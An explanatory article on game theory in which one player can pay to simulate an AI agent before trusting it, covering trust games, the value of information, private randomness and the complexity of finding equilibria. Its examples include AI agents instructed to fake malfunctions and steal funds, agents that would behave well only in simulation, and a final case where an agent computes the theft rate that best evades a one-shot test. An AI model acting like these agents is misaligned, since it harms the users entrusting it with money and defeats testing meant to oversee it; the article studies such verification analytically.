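# Games in which one AI agent can simulate another before acting

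## What changes when one agent can run a copy of another before acting?

A simulation game is a game-theory model in which one player can pay to run a copy of another and see what that player will do before choosing an action. The simulated player is typically an AI agent. Its behaviour depends on its code, and anyone who has the code can run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), which nobody can do with a human business partner. Researchers study these games mainly to find out whether this predictability makes trust easier, and for whom.

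The question in its present form comes from two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a research agenda for the game theory of advanced AI agents. Their example is the trust game, which experimental economists have long used to study how people behave. Player 1 may hand over $10. The money triples on the way, so player 2 receives $30 and may then send back any part of it, say $15. Both would end up better off than if no money had moved. But once the $30 has arrived, player 2 gains nothing by returning any of it. Player 1 can see this coming, and so the standard analysis predicts that player 1 keeps the $10. (People in experiments generally do give, in both roles.)

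If the players are AI agents, player 1 can run player 2's code before acting. When player 2 finds itself holding $30, it may be the real player 2 or a copy that player 1 is running to see whether player 2 would pay anything back. The real player 2 earns the most by keeping everything, but a copy should pay some back, because player 2's interests are in the real world, and player 1 will hand over money there only if the copy pays.

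How these considerations balance depends on how often player 1 simulates. Suppose that with probability *s*, player 1 simulates and gives the $10 only if the copy pays, and that the rest of the time it gives the $10 without checking. An agent that always returns $15 keeps $15 every time. An agent that never returns anything keeps $30 when player 1 doesn't simulate and gets nothing when it does, for an average of $30(1 − *s*). Returning the money is therefore the better policy whenever *s* is above one half. But player 1 also chooses *s*, in its own interest. Conitzer and Oesterheld left open how to model such interactions, what their equilibria are like, and how to compute them.

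### Some game theory, and one idea from philosophy

A payoff table lists what each player gets for every combination of actions. A pure strategy is a single action, while a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities and is judged by its average payoff. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* likens this to a physical system at rest, whose internal forces stay balanced until something outside disturbs it.

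A stable outcome can still be a bad one. In the trust game without simulation, no money moves in equilibrium, although both players would prefer the exchange. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off, and a strict one if every player gains.

One way out of a bad equilibrium is commitment, in which a player fixes its action first, where the other can see it. The encyclopedia gives the example of Cortez, who burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat, and made sure the Aztecs saw the fire. If player 2 could publicly bind itself to returning $15, player 1 would hand over the $10. An agent's code seems like an excellent way to make such a commitment, but running the code costs something, so the other player has to decide whether to run it.

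Describing the copy's situation requires a distinction from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) between uncertainty about what the world is like and uncertainty about where or when you are in it. In Elga's example, researchers put you to sleep, wake you once or twice depending on a coin toss, and give you a drug that makes you forget each waking. You know exactly how the experiment works, but when you wake, you don't know whether it is the first or second time.

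An agent that may be a copy faces what philosophers call self-locating uncertainty. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine an opponent who simulates the agent once with probability one half and otherwise not at all. When the agent is about to act, some philosophers would put the probability that the opponent never simulates at one half, because that was the chance at the outset. Others would say one third, because the agent acts twice if it is simulated and only once if it isn't, so finding itself about to act is some evidence of simulation. The dispute is unsettled, and it matters in practice because an agent that uses the wrong probabilities will make worse decisions.

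### The model

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, found a way to study the strategic question without settling the philosophical one. They start from any two-player game with a payoff table, the base game, and give player 1 (the simulator) one additional action, *S*. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the two players' payoffs, *b* for the action that player 2 (the simulated player) has chosen, and *c* for the cost of simulating, in the same units as the payoffs. Then

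*u*₁(*S*, *b*) = max over *a* of *u*₁(*a*, *b*) − *c*

*u*₂(*S*, *b*) = *u*₂(*a*\*, *b*), where *a*\* is player 1's best response to *b*.

Player 1 pays *c*, learns *b*, and plays the best reply to it, and player 2 receives the resulting payoff. If several replies are equally good for player 1, a rule fixed in advance picks among them. The result is an ordinary game with one more row in its table, so the usual definition of Nash equilibrium applies directly.

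Player 2 here is the owner of the AI agent. The owner chooses the agent's behaviour once, without knowing whether player 1 will simulate, and that choice applies to both the copy and the real agent. The owner therefore needs to know only how often player 1 simulates. Unlike the agent holding $30, the owner doesn't have to consider whether the reasoning is happening in the copy or in the real agent.

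This simple picture depends on strong assumptions. Simulation reveals the exact action the agent will take, including the result of any random draw. Only player 1 can simulate, which avoids the regress of two agents each running a copy of the other. The simulated agent either does not learn that it is in a simulation or cannot react to this. Otherwise the owner could write an agent that behaves well in simulation and badly outside it, and simulating it would be useless to player 1.

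Kovařík and colleagues also assume that player 1 always plays a best response after simulating. This prevents player 1 from bullying a cooperative agent's owner by threatening to walk away unless the owner offers a larger share. Walking away would hurt player 1 too, so under this assumption it would never carry out the threat. They concede that the assumption somewhat limits how widely their results apply.

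### Alice and Bobble

The main example is a trust game with higher stakes. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she accepts and the AI cooperates, the arrangement earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and steal all $150,000. If Alice declines the offer, nobody gains or loses anything.

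Bobble wants the business, so it shares enough of the AI's source code for a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and report what it will do. Alice can hire a programmer to do this for $7,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first. The top two rows show the base game.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
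| Alice simulates (*c* = 7) | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The bottom row follows from the definition of *S*. If the simulation shows that the AI will cooperate, Alice trusts it and nets 25 − 7 = 18. If it shows that the AI will defect, she walks out and loses only the programmer's fee.

Without the bottom row, Alice walks out and both players get nothing. If she trusted with any positive probability, Bobble would do better by defecting, since 150 beats 25. She would then expect to lose her savings by trusting, so she leaves. Once she is certain to leave, Bobble's instructions no longer affect either payoff, and Bobble may cooperate some of the time. The outcome is stable as long as Bobble defects at least 20% of the time, the point at which trusting stops being profitable for Alice (25 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.2 = 0).

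An arrangement in which Alice always simulates and Bobble always cooperates, for payoffs of 18 and 25, is unstable. If Bobble is certain to cooperate, Alice learns nothing from the programmer's report and does better to save the $7,000 and trust blindly. But if she trusts blindly, Bobble does better to defect.

Economists ran into the same difficulty earlier, in games where one side moves first and the other can pay to observe the move. Morgan and Várdy (2013) proved that in many standard games of this type, even a small observation cost leaves the players with the payoffs they would get if the first move were invisible. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) credit Várdy with studying the simulation setting itself as early as 2004, although that work focused more on what commitment is worth to the player who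 makes it than on whether both players gain.

In the trust game, randomising preserves most of the benefit. A player mixes two actions only if both earn the same on average, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one. So Bobble has to defect just often enough to leave Alice indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating, and Alice has to simulate just often enough to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

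Let *q* be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's average payoffs are

trust: 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 25 − 125*q*

simulate: 18(1 − *q*) − 7*q* = 18 − 25*q*

These are equal when 100*q* = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. At that rate, simulating is worth exactly its $7,000 price, because compared with blind trust it saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected and nothing otherwise.

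Suppose Alice trusts blindly with probability *t* and simulates Bobble otherwise. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether or not she simulates. Defecting earns Bobble 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates, which averages 150*t*. The two payoffs are equal when *t* = 25/150, so Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

Putting *q* = 0.07 into either of Alice's formulas gives 16.25. She gets 0 by walking out, so she has no reason to leave. Bobble averages 25. Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000 compared with the base game, a strict Pareto improvement.

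Some theft would still occur. In a thousand such encounters, Alice would on average check a cooperative AI and hire it 775 times, and hire a cooperative one unchecked 155 times. She would pay the fee and catch a defector about 58 times, and Bobble would take her savings about 12 times. If she could commit to simulating every time, Bobble would always cooperate and she would make $18,000. She makes $1,750 less than that because she is tempted to skip the check.

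### The bad equilibrium survives

Adding the option to simulate does not remove the old outcome, in which Alice leaves. Suppose she expects Bobble to defect nearly always. Trusting Bobble would be ruinous, and if she spent $7,000 on a simulation, she would nearly always learn that she should leave. So she leaves without simulating. Bobble then gains nothing by switching to a cooperative AI, since Alice will leave without running it.

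For this equilibrium to hold, Alice must also have nothing to gain from simulating. Her expected gain, 25(1 − *q*) − 7, must be no more than zero, so Bobble must defect at least 72% of the time, up from 20% in the game without simulation. Both players still get zero. Kovařík and colleagues thus find two types of equilibrium in the game with simulation, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them.

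In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on risks from AI, Oesterheld described this as a common pattern: more opportunities for good equilibria often mean more equilibria overall, which typically makes things harder. Alice and Bobble's situation is comparatively easy because they prefer the same equilibrium, but each still has to expect the other to play its part.

### Newcomb's problem

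Philosophers have argued for decades about a related case, Newcomb's problem. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000 in box A, and has put $1 million in box B only if it predicted that you would take B alone. You may take B or both boxes. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) recounts that Robert Nozick noticed a conflict between two accepted principles here. Expected utility favours taking only B, since people who do so nearly always find the million, but dominance favours taking both, since adding A gets you $1,000 more whatever is already in B.

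One can read this as a trust game with simulation, in which taking one box is cooperating and filling box B is trusting. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, note that scenarios like Newcomb's may turn out to be incoherent because nobody specifies how the predictor predicts so well. AI agents make the story more concrete, because Alice predicts by running her copy of the program.

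Newcomb's predictor, unlike Alice, is generally not a player. Its behaviour is fixed, for instance to predict every time and respond accordingly, and it has no costs to save. If such a predictor took Alice's place, Bobble would cooperate every time. The 7% defection rate exists only because Bobble knows that Alice is weighing her own costs.

The clash of principles also disappears. The contents of Newcomb's box are fixed before you choose, but Bobble writes the AI's instructions before Alice decides whether to run them, so the instructions help cause what she does next. And defection does not dominate in Bobble's table, because it earns 125 more than cooperation when Alice trusts blindly but 25 less when she simulates.

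## When does simulation help both players, and when does it hurt them?

The programmer's $7,000 fee was arbitrary, and the good equilibrium between Alice and Bobble changes with it. How it changes depends on what a simulation is worth to Alice before she pays for it.

Kovařík and colleagues call this the value of information of simulating. If player 2 plays each action *b* with probability *π*₂(*b*), then

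VoI = Σ over *b* of *π*₂(*b*) · [max over *a* of *u*₁(*a*, *b*)] − max over *a* of *u*₁(*a*, *π*₂)

The first term is player 1's average payoff from learning each action and playing the best reply to it. The second is the highest average payoff player 1 can get by choosing a reply without knowing the action. Simulating therefore gives player 1 the second term plus VoI, minus *c*. If VoI is greater than *c*, player 1 always simulates, and if it is smaller, player 1 never does. So in any equilibrium where player 1 simulates only some of the time, VoI equals *c*.

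Suppose Bobble defects with probability *q*. If Alice knows what Bobble will do, she trusts it when it will cooperate and walks out otherwise, so she earns 25(1 − *q*) on average. If she doesn't know, she earns 25 − 125*q* on average by trusting and 0 by walking out, so walking out is better once *q* passes 20%. Her gain from knowing is therefore 100*q* up to that point and 25(1 − *q*) above it. The gain peaks at 20 when *q* is 20%, and it is zero when Bobble always cooperates or always defects, because Alice then already knows what the programmer would find.

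So a simulation is never worth more than $20,000 to Alice, whatever Bobble does. If the programmer charges more than that, Alice never simulates, and the only equilibria left are those in which she walks out.

### Changing the cost

When the fee is between zero and $20,000, Bobble defects with probability *c*/100 in the good equilibrium, where *c* is the fee in thousands of dollars. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 at any fee in this range, and her payoff is 25 − 1.25*c* thousand dollars. The table shows the good equilibrium wherever one exists, with money in thousands of dollars. It follows from the equilibria that Kovařík and colleagues list for each range of fees.

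| Fee | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (a subsidy) | never | always | 26 | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| above 20 | at least 20% | never | 0 | 0 |

Alice simulates at the same rate when the fee falls, because her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't include the fee. The lower fee instead leads Bobble to defect less often. If Bobble still defected 7% of the time after the fee fell to $1,000, Alice would simulate every time, and Bobble would then do better to cooperate. In the new equilibrium, Bobble defects 1% of the time, and all of the gain from the lower fee goes to Alice.

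Kovařík and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every game with a finite payoff table. A finite number of breakpoints divide the possible values of the cost *c* into intervals. As *c* changes within an interval, the players can stay in equilibrium with the simulator keeping the same strategy and the simulated player changing its probabilities linearly.

Equilibria can appear or vanish at a breakpoint. An equilibrium of the base game is also an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when the simulation cost *c* is at least as large as the value of information (VoI). If player 2's strategy in that equilibrium is pure, simulation reveals nothing new, so VoI is zero and the equilibrium survives at any cost from zero upwards. That is why Alice may still walk out on a Bobble that always defects, even if the programmer would simulate it for free.

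This outcome disappears if somebody pays Alice to simulate. Simulating is then her best action whatever Bobble does, because it earns her the best-reply payoff plus the subsidy. Bobble knows that she will see its choice, so it is in effect committing to an action before she moves. It picks the action that gives it the highest payoff once Alice makes her best reply. Here that action is cooperation, and the result is a pure-commitment equilibrium.

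Bobble could provide the subsidy itself. If it refunded the $7,000 fee and added a dollar, Alice would always simulate, Bobble would always cooperate, and Bobble would make about $18,000. That is less than the $25,000 it makes in the good equilibrium, but it makes nothing if Alice walks out.

At the other extreme, player 1 never simulates in any game if *c* exceeds the gap between its highest payoff and the payoff it can guarantee itself. For Alice this gap is 25, but she already stops simulating at 20. When *c* is too high for player 1 to simulate, the game has the same equilibria as the base game.

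### When trust is the only obstacle

Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players do strictly better in every pure-commitment equilibrium, with player 2 committing, than in any Nash equilibrium of the base game. Alice and Bobble's game qualifies because they would get 25 each with commitment and get nothing in the base game's equilibrium. For all such games, they prove that if the amount deducted from player 1's payoff for simulating is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game.

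The theorem's one technical condition is that player 1's best replies to any given action must all give player 2 the same payoff. Otherwise, player 2's payoff from an action would depend on how player 1 breaks ties.

The proof generalises the calculation for Alice and Bobble. Let *b* be the action that player 2 would most like to commit to, and let *a* be player 1's best reply. These two actions can't form an equilibrium of the base game, because their payoffs are strictly better than those of every such equilibrium. Player 1 has no reason to switch from *a*, so some other action, *d*, must give player 2 a higher payoff than *b* while player 1 plays *a*. But *d* gives player 2 a lower payoff than *b* if player 1 anticipates it, since otherwise player 2 would be just as happy to commit to *d*.

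Player 1 can therefore mix *a* with simulating so that player 2's expected gain from *d* equals its expected loss. For Bobble the gain is 125 and the loss is 25, so Alice simulates with probability 125/(125 + 25), or five sixths. If player 2 could gain from several deviations, player 1 has to simulate often enough to deter the one with the highest ratio of gain to loss.

Player 2, meanwhile, plays *d* just often enough to make a simulation worth *c*. This probability is proportional to *c*, so as simulation gets cheaper it shrinks towards zero and the payoffs approach those of *a* and *b*. At some point both players must be doing better than in any equilibrium of the base game. (If player 2 has several equally good commitments with no best reply in common, a separate argument gives an equilibrium in which player 1 always simulates.)

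How low the simulation cost must be varies from game to game, and the theorem doesn't give a threshold. The players also still need to coordinate. In one variant of the trust game, there are two ways to trust and two ways to cooperate, and each player loses 999 if their choices don't match. With simulation, that game can have several equilibria, and the players have to settle on the same one.

### Why the simulated player has to be unpredictable

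Alice pays for simulations only because Bobble sometimes defects. In the economists' games of costly observation, the leader corresponds to Bobble and the follower to Alice. The follower likewise pays to see the leader's move only when unsure what it is. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies such games with two players and finite payoff tables.

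*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) summarises Várdy's result. In pure-strategy equilibria, the leader's advantage from moving first disappears, however small the cost of observing the leader's move. When mixed strategies are allowed, a low enough cost restores the advantage.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, use the value of information to explain why pure and mixed equilibria differ. In a pure equilibrium, the follower already predicts the leader's move correctly and won't pay to see it. The leader knows this and plays as if the move were hidden. In a mixed equilibrium, the follower knows only the probabilities of the leader's moves, so seeing the actual move can be worth paying for.

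They also note that the follower's decision to look can come before or after the leader moves without affecting the outcome, provided the leader can't see the decision. This makes Várdy's game strategically very close to the simulation game. Bobble's payoffs also fit Várdy's result, since at any fee below $20,000 it earns the same $25,000 it would earn by committing openly.

In some games the leader never randomizes. Morgan and Várdy consider contests such as lobbying, where each side can spend any amount and the leader's payoff is strictly concave in its own spending. One amount is then better for the leader than any other amount or any gamble among amounts. The leader always chooses it, so if looking has any positive cost, the follower never looks and moving first is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies to the quantity and price competition games in *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan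 and Várdy, 2013). The trust theorem covers only games with finitely many actions, where player 1 can keep player 2 indifferent between two separate actions. Low-cost simulation might not help with an AI agent whose owner chooses from a continuous range.

Unpredictability can also come from luck rather than deliberate randomising. In a long-jump competition, for example, the second jumper can see how far the first one jumped, which depends partly on luck. Morgan and Várdy show that in tournaments like this, looking is worth a small deduction from the second player's payoff even when the first player's effort is entirely predictable, and the first player keeps the full value of commitment.

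Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real followers are nearly always a little unsure of a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so the pure-strategy result rarely applies in practice. They cite laboratory experiments by Morgan and Várdy in which the leader's advantage survived at low observation costs and disappeared at high ones. Similarly, simulation can be valuable to Alice even if Bobble doesn't randomize. If 7% of the companies offering such an AI were crooked and she couldn't tell which, a simulation would be worth the same $7,000 to her.

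### Games in which simulation does harm

The trust theorem doesn't cover games with other obstacles to cooperation, or games where the players have nothing to cooperate on, such as zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Kovařík and colleagues prove that adding simulation to a zero-sum game, at any cost, never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, player 2 pays player 1 one dollar, and otherwise player 1 pays player 2 one dollar. Without simulation, player 1 loses 80 cents a round on average. If a simulation costs 50 cents, player 1 simulates every time and wins every round, making 50 cents after paying for the simulation, while player 2 loses a dollar.

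The simulator can also be the one who loses. Kovařík and colleagues call the following example the commitment game.

| | Player 2 plays *L* | Player 2 plays *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays *U* | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays *D* | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 plays *L*, which gives it a payoff one higher than *R* whatever player 1 does. Player 1's best response is *D*, so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. But if player 1 were sure to see player 2's choice before acting, player 2 would play *R* instead, because player 1's best response to *R* is *U*, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2.

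When simulating reduces player 1's payoff by only a small amount *c*, the game therefore gains an equilibrium in which player 2 plays *L* with probability *c*/2 and *R* otherwise, while player 1 simulates half the time and plays *U* the other half. Player 2 gets 2, and player 1 gets 1 − *c*/2, about half of what it had before. The old equilibrium also remains unless simulation is subsidised, in which case only the outcome that player 2 prefers is left.

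Having the option to simulate can hurt player 1, even though player 1 is free not to use it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, drawing on work by Neyman, discuss a similar case in which two firms choose how much to produce. The second firm earns 6 if it can't see the first firm's choice and only 2 if it can. It does worse because the first firm knows its choice can be seen; the extra information alone would not hurt the second firm.

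In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game has one equilibrium that favours player 1, one that favours player 2, and a mixed one that is worse for both. If player 1 is subsidised to simulate player 2, only the equilibrium that favours player 2 remains, because player 2 can drive straight on knowing that player 1 will see this and swerve. Whether this hurts player 1 depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

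Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, player 1 proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. Player 2 would keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If player 1 guesses the password, it steals the money and gets 200, while player 2 gets −10. If player 1 guesses wrong, it goes to jail and gets −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation player 1 doesn't guess, and the business goes ahead.

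A simulation that reveals player 2's exact choice also reveals the password (revealing only that player 2 picks at random would be harmless). If the simulation costs less than 100, player 1 gains by paying for it and stealing the money, so player 2 has reason to refuse the project. Player 2 won't refuse every time, because player 1 wouldn't pay to simulate a partner who always refuses. But if refusing gives both players zero and a simulation costs 1, player 2 agrees only 1% of the time. Player 1's average payoff falls from 100 to 1, and player 2's falls from 100 to 0.

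In some games, simulation helps only at an intermediate cost. Kovařík and colleagues combine the joint project with a number-guessing game. The guessing game has stakes of 150 and so many numbers that player 1 almost always loses unless it simulates. Either player can walk out for a payoff of zero. If neither does, player 2 chooses which game they play. Without simulation, player 2 would choose the guessing game, so player 1 walks out. With free simulation, player 1 would win the guessing game and steal the money in the joint project, so player 2 walks out.

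Now suppose a simulation costs 101. Player 1 gains only 100 by stealing the money, so it wouldn't simulate for that alone, but it would simulate to win the guessing game instead of losing it, which gains it 300. In one equilibrium, player 2 chooses the joint project more than 99% of the time and player 1 simulates about a quarter of the time. Player 1 has to decide whether to simulate before it knows which game player 2 has chosen, so it sometimes finds a password and steals the money. The players still average about 100 and 75, whereas both would get nothing if simulation were free or unavailable. Player 2 would do better if the guessing game had a larger penalty for being caught, because player 1 would then need fewer simulations to deter player 2 from choosing that game, and would steal less often.

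### How hard it is to tell

Because the effects vary so much, Kovařík and colleagues recommend working out whether simulation would help before introducing it or changing its cost. For many games this is easy. They consider games with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs with no coincidental ties. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range are generic with probability 1. If the simulation cost *c* is positive but below the first breakpoint above zero, every equilibrium of such a game with simulation is either pure or has each player mixing exactly two actions.

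This makes the search short. Looking up player 1's best reply to each action of player 2 leaves at most as many candidate pairs as the table has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. Each pair has at most two deviations to consider, and each deviation leads to a small game with two actions per player. The time needed to find all the equilibria grows in proportion to the number of cells in the table. In this sense, simulation that uses few resources can make a game easier to solve than it would be without simulation.

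Finding the equilibria for every simulation cost can be harder, because the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the number of options. Suppose two people want to meet in one of several cafés and can't agree on which. For any selection of the cafés, the base game has an equilibrium in which both people choose at random among only those. Each selection can have its own breakpoint, so with ten cafés there can be about a thousand breakpoints.

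Ties between payoffs can make a game with simulation hard to analyse, even when simulating takes little from the simulator's payoff. Such ties are common in games where one player can end the interaction. Alice and Bobble's table has one, because walking out gives the same payoffs whatever Bobble has chosen. To show how hard the analysis can get, Kovařík and colleagues place an arbitrary game inside a trust game, so that the players reach it only if player 1 trusts and player 2 defects. They sometimes reach it in equilibrium, so solving the trust game with simulation requires solving the game inside it, which can be as hard as solving any game of its size.

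Deciding whether simulation helps can also be hard. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the base game. A co-NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. Their proof uses games in which simulation gives player 1 a known payoff. In these games, simulation helps only if no equilibrium of the base game gives player 1 more, and checking this can mean ruling out a vast number of possible equilibria.

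## What if the simulation does not reveal what the agent will really do?

So far, Alice's programmer has always been right about what the AI would do with her money. But the programmer could be wrong if the AI uses random numbers that its copy can't reproduce, or if the AI that Alice ends up dealing with doesn't behave like the copy in the sandbox.

### Private randomness

A program can take its random numbers from a physical source, such as a quantum device, so a copy running elsewhere will get different ones. Kovařík and colleagues study this case in their 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation. They call the kind of simulation described so far pure-strategy simulation. In mixed-strategy simulation, the simulator learns only the probability of each action the agent might take, not the result of any random draw.

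Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and the robot picks each action with probability one third. Pure-strategy simulation shows Alice the robot's action, so she can win every round, while mixed-strategy simulation shows her only that the three actions are equally likely, which doesn't help her. But Bob could instead have three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and send one at random. Either kind of simulation then reveals the action, because Bob has made the random choice before Alice runs the simulation.

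With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice has a reason to pay only if she is unsure which robot Bob has sent. If he always sends the same one, she already knows its probabilities in equilibrium, however much it randomises. Every equilibrium of the base game therefore remains an equilibrium at any positive simulation cost. Pure-strategy simulation at a low cost would eliminate many of them, including the one in rock-paper-scissors.

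### How trust unravels

The paper's main example is a trust game with new payoffs. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. The loan earns a $40,000 profit, which Alice and Bob split, unless the robot steals the loan. The table lists payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first. Simulating costs $2,000. The middle row becomes relevant later.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
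| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With pure-strategy simulation, this game works like Alice and Bobble's. Bob defects 2% of the time, and Alice averages 17.6 and Bob 20.

Suppose Alice can learn only how likely Bob's robot is to cooperate, and Bob plans to send one that always cooperates. He would do better to send one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates it, she sees a 1% risk of theft and trusts it anyway, since that still earns her 18.8 on average. Bob's average rises from 20 to 20.8.

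The same reasoning leads Bob to lower the robot's cooperation rate further. At 85%, trusting the robot earns Alice exactly 2, which just covers the fee. But she has already spent the fee when she reads the report, so she will trust any robot that earns her zero or more from then on (the model assumes that she breaks ties in Bob's favour). The lowest cooperation rate she will accept satisfies 20*p* = 100(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5/6. A robot that cooperates at this rate earns Bob 33.3 whenever Alice trusts it, and it serves him at least as well as any more cooperative robot whatever Alice does.

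So Alice makes nothing after simulating any robot that Bob would send, and she can't recover the simulation fee. She therefore stops simulating. Bob then does best by sending a robot that always defects, so Alice walks out and Bob makes nothing. He would make 20 if he sent a robot whose random draws Alice could reproduce.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this happens in every game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The trust game is in effect such a game, because the robot's choice matters only once it has the money. In general, Bob can send a robot that responds as harshly as possible to every move but one. If Alice makes that one move, the robot gives her no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway. Simulation then earns her nothing extra to set against its cost. (The proof assumes that the robot never picks a response that is worse for both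 players than another it could have chosen.)

### Partial trust

The middle row of the table changes the result. For instance, Alice might secretly register her business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks. This reduces both her profits and the amount the robot can steal, and the robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen.

If a report shows that the robot cooperates with probability *p*, Alice earns 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average by trusting it fully and 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*) by trusting it partially. These are equal at *p* = 75/85, or about 88.2%. Below that rate she switches to partial trust, which is worth much less to Bob, so he has a reason not to let the rate fall any lower. At exactly that rate, Alice earns 5.9 on average under either kind of trust, and she can pay for simulations out of that.

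She still needs to be unsure which robot she faces. Suppose Bob sends the 88.2% robot most of the time and a robot that always defects with probability *d*. Alice's average payoffs are

trust partially without simulating: 5.9(1 − *d*) − 25*d*

simulate: 5.9(1 − *d*) − 2

When she simulates, she fully trusts the first robot and walks out on the second. The two payoffs are equal when 25*d* = 2, so Bob sends the defector 8% of the time.

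Bob's 88.2% robot earns him 29.4 if Alice simulates and 11.8 if she trusts it partially. The defector earns him 0 if she simulates and 25 if she trusts it partially. Bob is indifferent between the two robots when Alice simulates about 31% of the time and trusts partially otherwise. Alice then averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, while both would get nothing without simulation. Neither can do better by switching. Blind full trust would lose Alice 2.6 on average, and the best robot that defects more often but still earns partial trust would get Bob 14.3.

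Private randomness is still expensive, mostly for Alice, who would make 17.6 at the same fee if she could predict the robot's exact action. The arrangement is also more fragile, because Alice does better to walk out once the fee passes about $4,800.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap mixed-strategy simulation helps both players in a whole class of games with graded trust, under two main conditions. First, some lower level of trust must offer a better return on the amount at risk than full trust does. In the example, partial trust offers 40 cents for each dollar at risk and full trust only 20. Without this condition, Alice could do as well by choosing at random between full trust and walking out, so the option of partial trust would change nothing. Second, Bob must gain enough from full trust that he won't settle for less of it in order to defect more.

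### Other games where probabilities are enough

Alice may also be unsure about something other than Bob's honesty. In another example from the same paper, the players must first choose the same one of two joint projects and then play a trust game within it. If they cooperate, each gets 20. If Bob steals, he gains 40 and Alice loses 99. If Alice walks out of the trust game, she gets 9 in one project or 10 in the other, but Bob loses 99. Either player can stay out from the start for a payoff of 1, and without simulation both do.

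When simulation is cheap, Bob usually sends his robot to the project Alice prefers, and occasionally to the other one, where he can get away with stealing slightly more. Alice pays for the report because it tells her where to go. Bob still leaves her only what she would get by walking out, but here that is 9 or 10 instead of nothing. Alice's payoff is a little under 10, and Bob's is about 21.7.

Neither mixed-strategy nor pure-strategy simulation is better in all games, because learning less can also be an advantage. When player 2 has a password to protect, mixed-strategy simulation shows only that the password is random, so player 2 can safely cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which mixed-strategy simulation helps both players but pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

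It can be hard to tell which case applies. Bob can choose from infinitely many robots, but he needs to consider only those at the points where Alice's best reply changes. In the partial-trust game, these are the robots that cooperate never, 5/7 of the time, 75/85 of the time and always. In larger games, the number of these points can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than every old one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. It is still NP-hard if we compare only one player's payoff, or the players' total payoff. The proof uses games where simulation certainly leads to a good outcome, but it is hard to tell whether the players could have done equally well without it.

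The analysis so far favors Alice by assuming that she learns the robot's exact probabilities for a single fee. A tester who can only run a program and watch it has to estimate those probabilities from a sample of its actions.

### Agents that can spot a test

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give a small example with a sample of one. An AI agent manages a user's money, and gets 1 for investing it and 3 for stealing it. The user first runs the agent once in simulation. If it steals there, it never receives the real money and gets 0. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality and doesn't remember having acted before, so it has to steal with the same probability *p* both times. Its average payoff is

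(1 − *p*) · [(1 − *p*) + 3*p*] = 1 + *p* − 2*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. The test catches the agent a quarter of the time, and the user still loses real money about 19% of the time. A second test would stop the theft, because (1 − *p*)² · (1 + 2*p*) is highest when *p* is zero.

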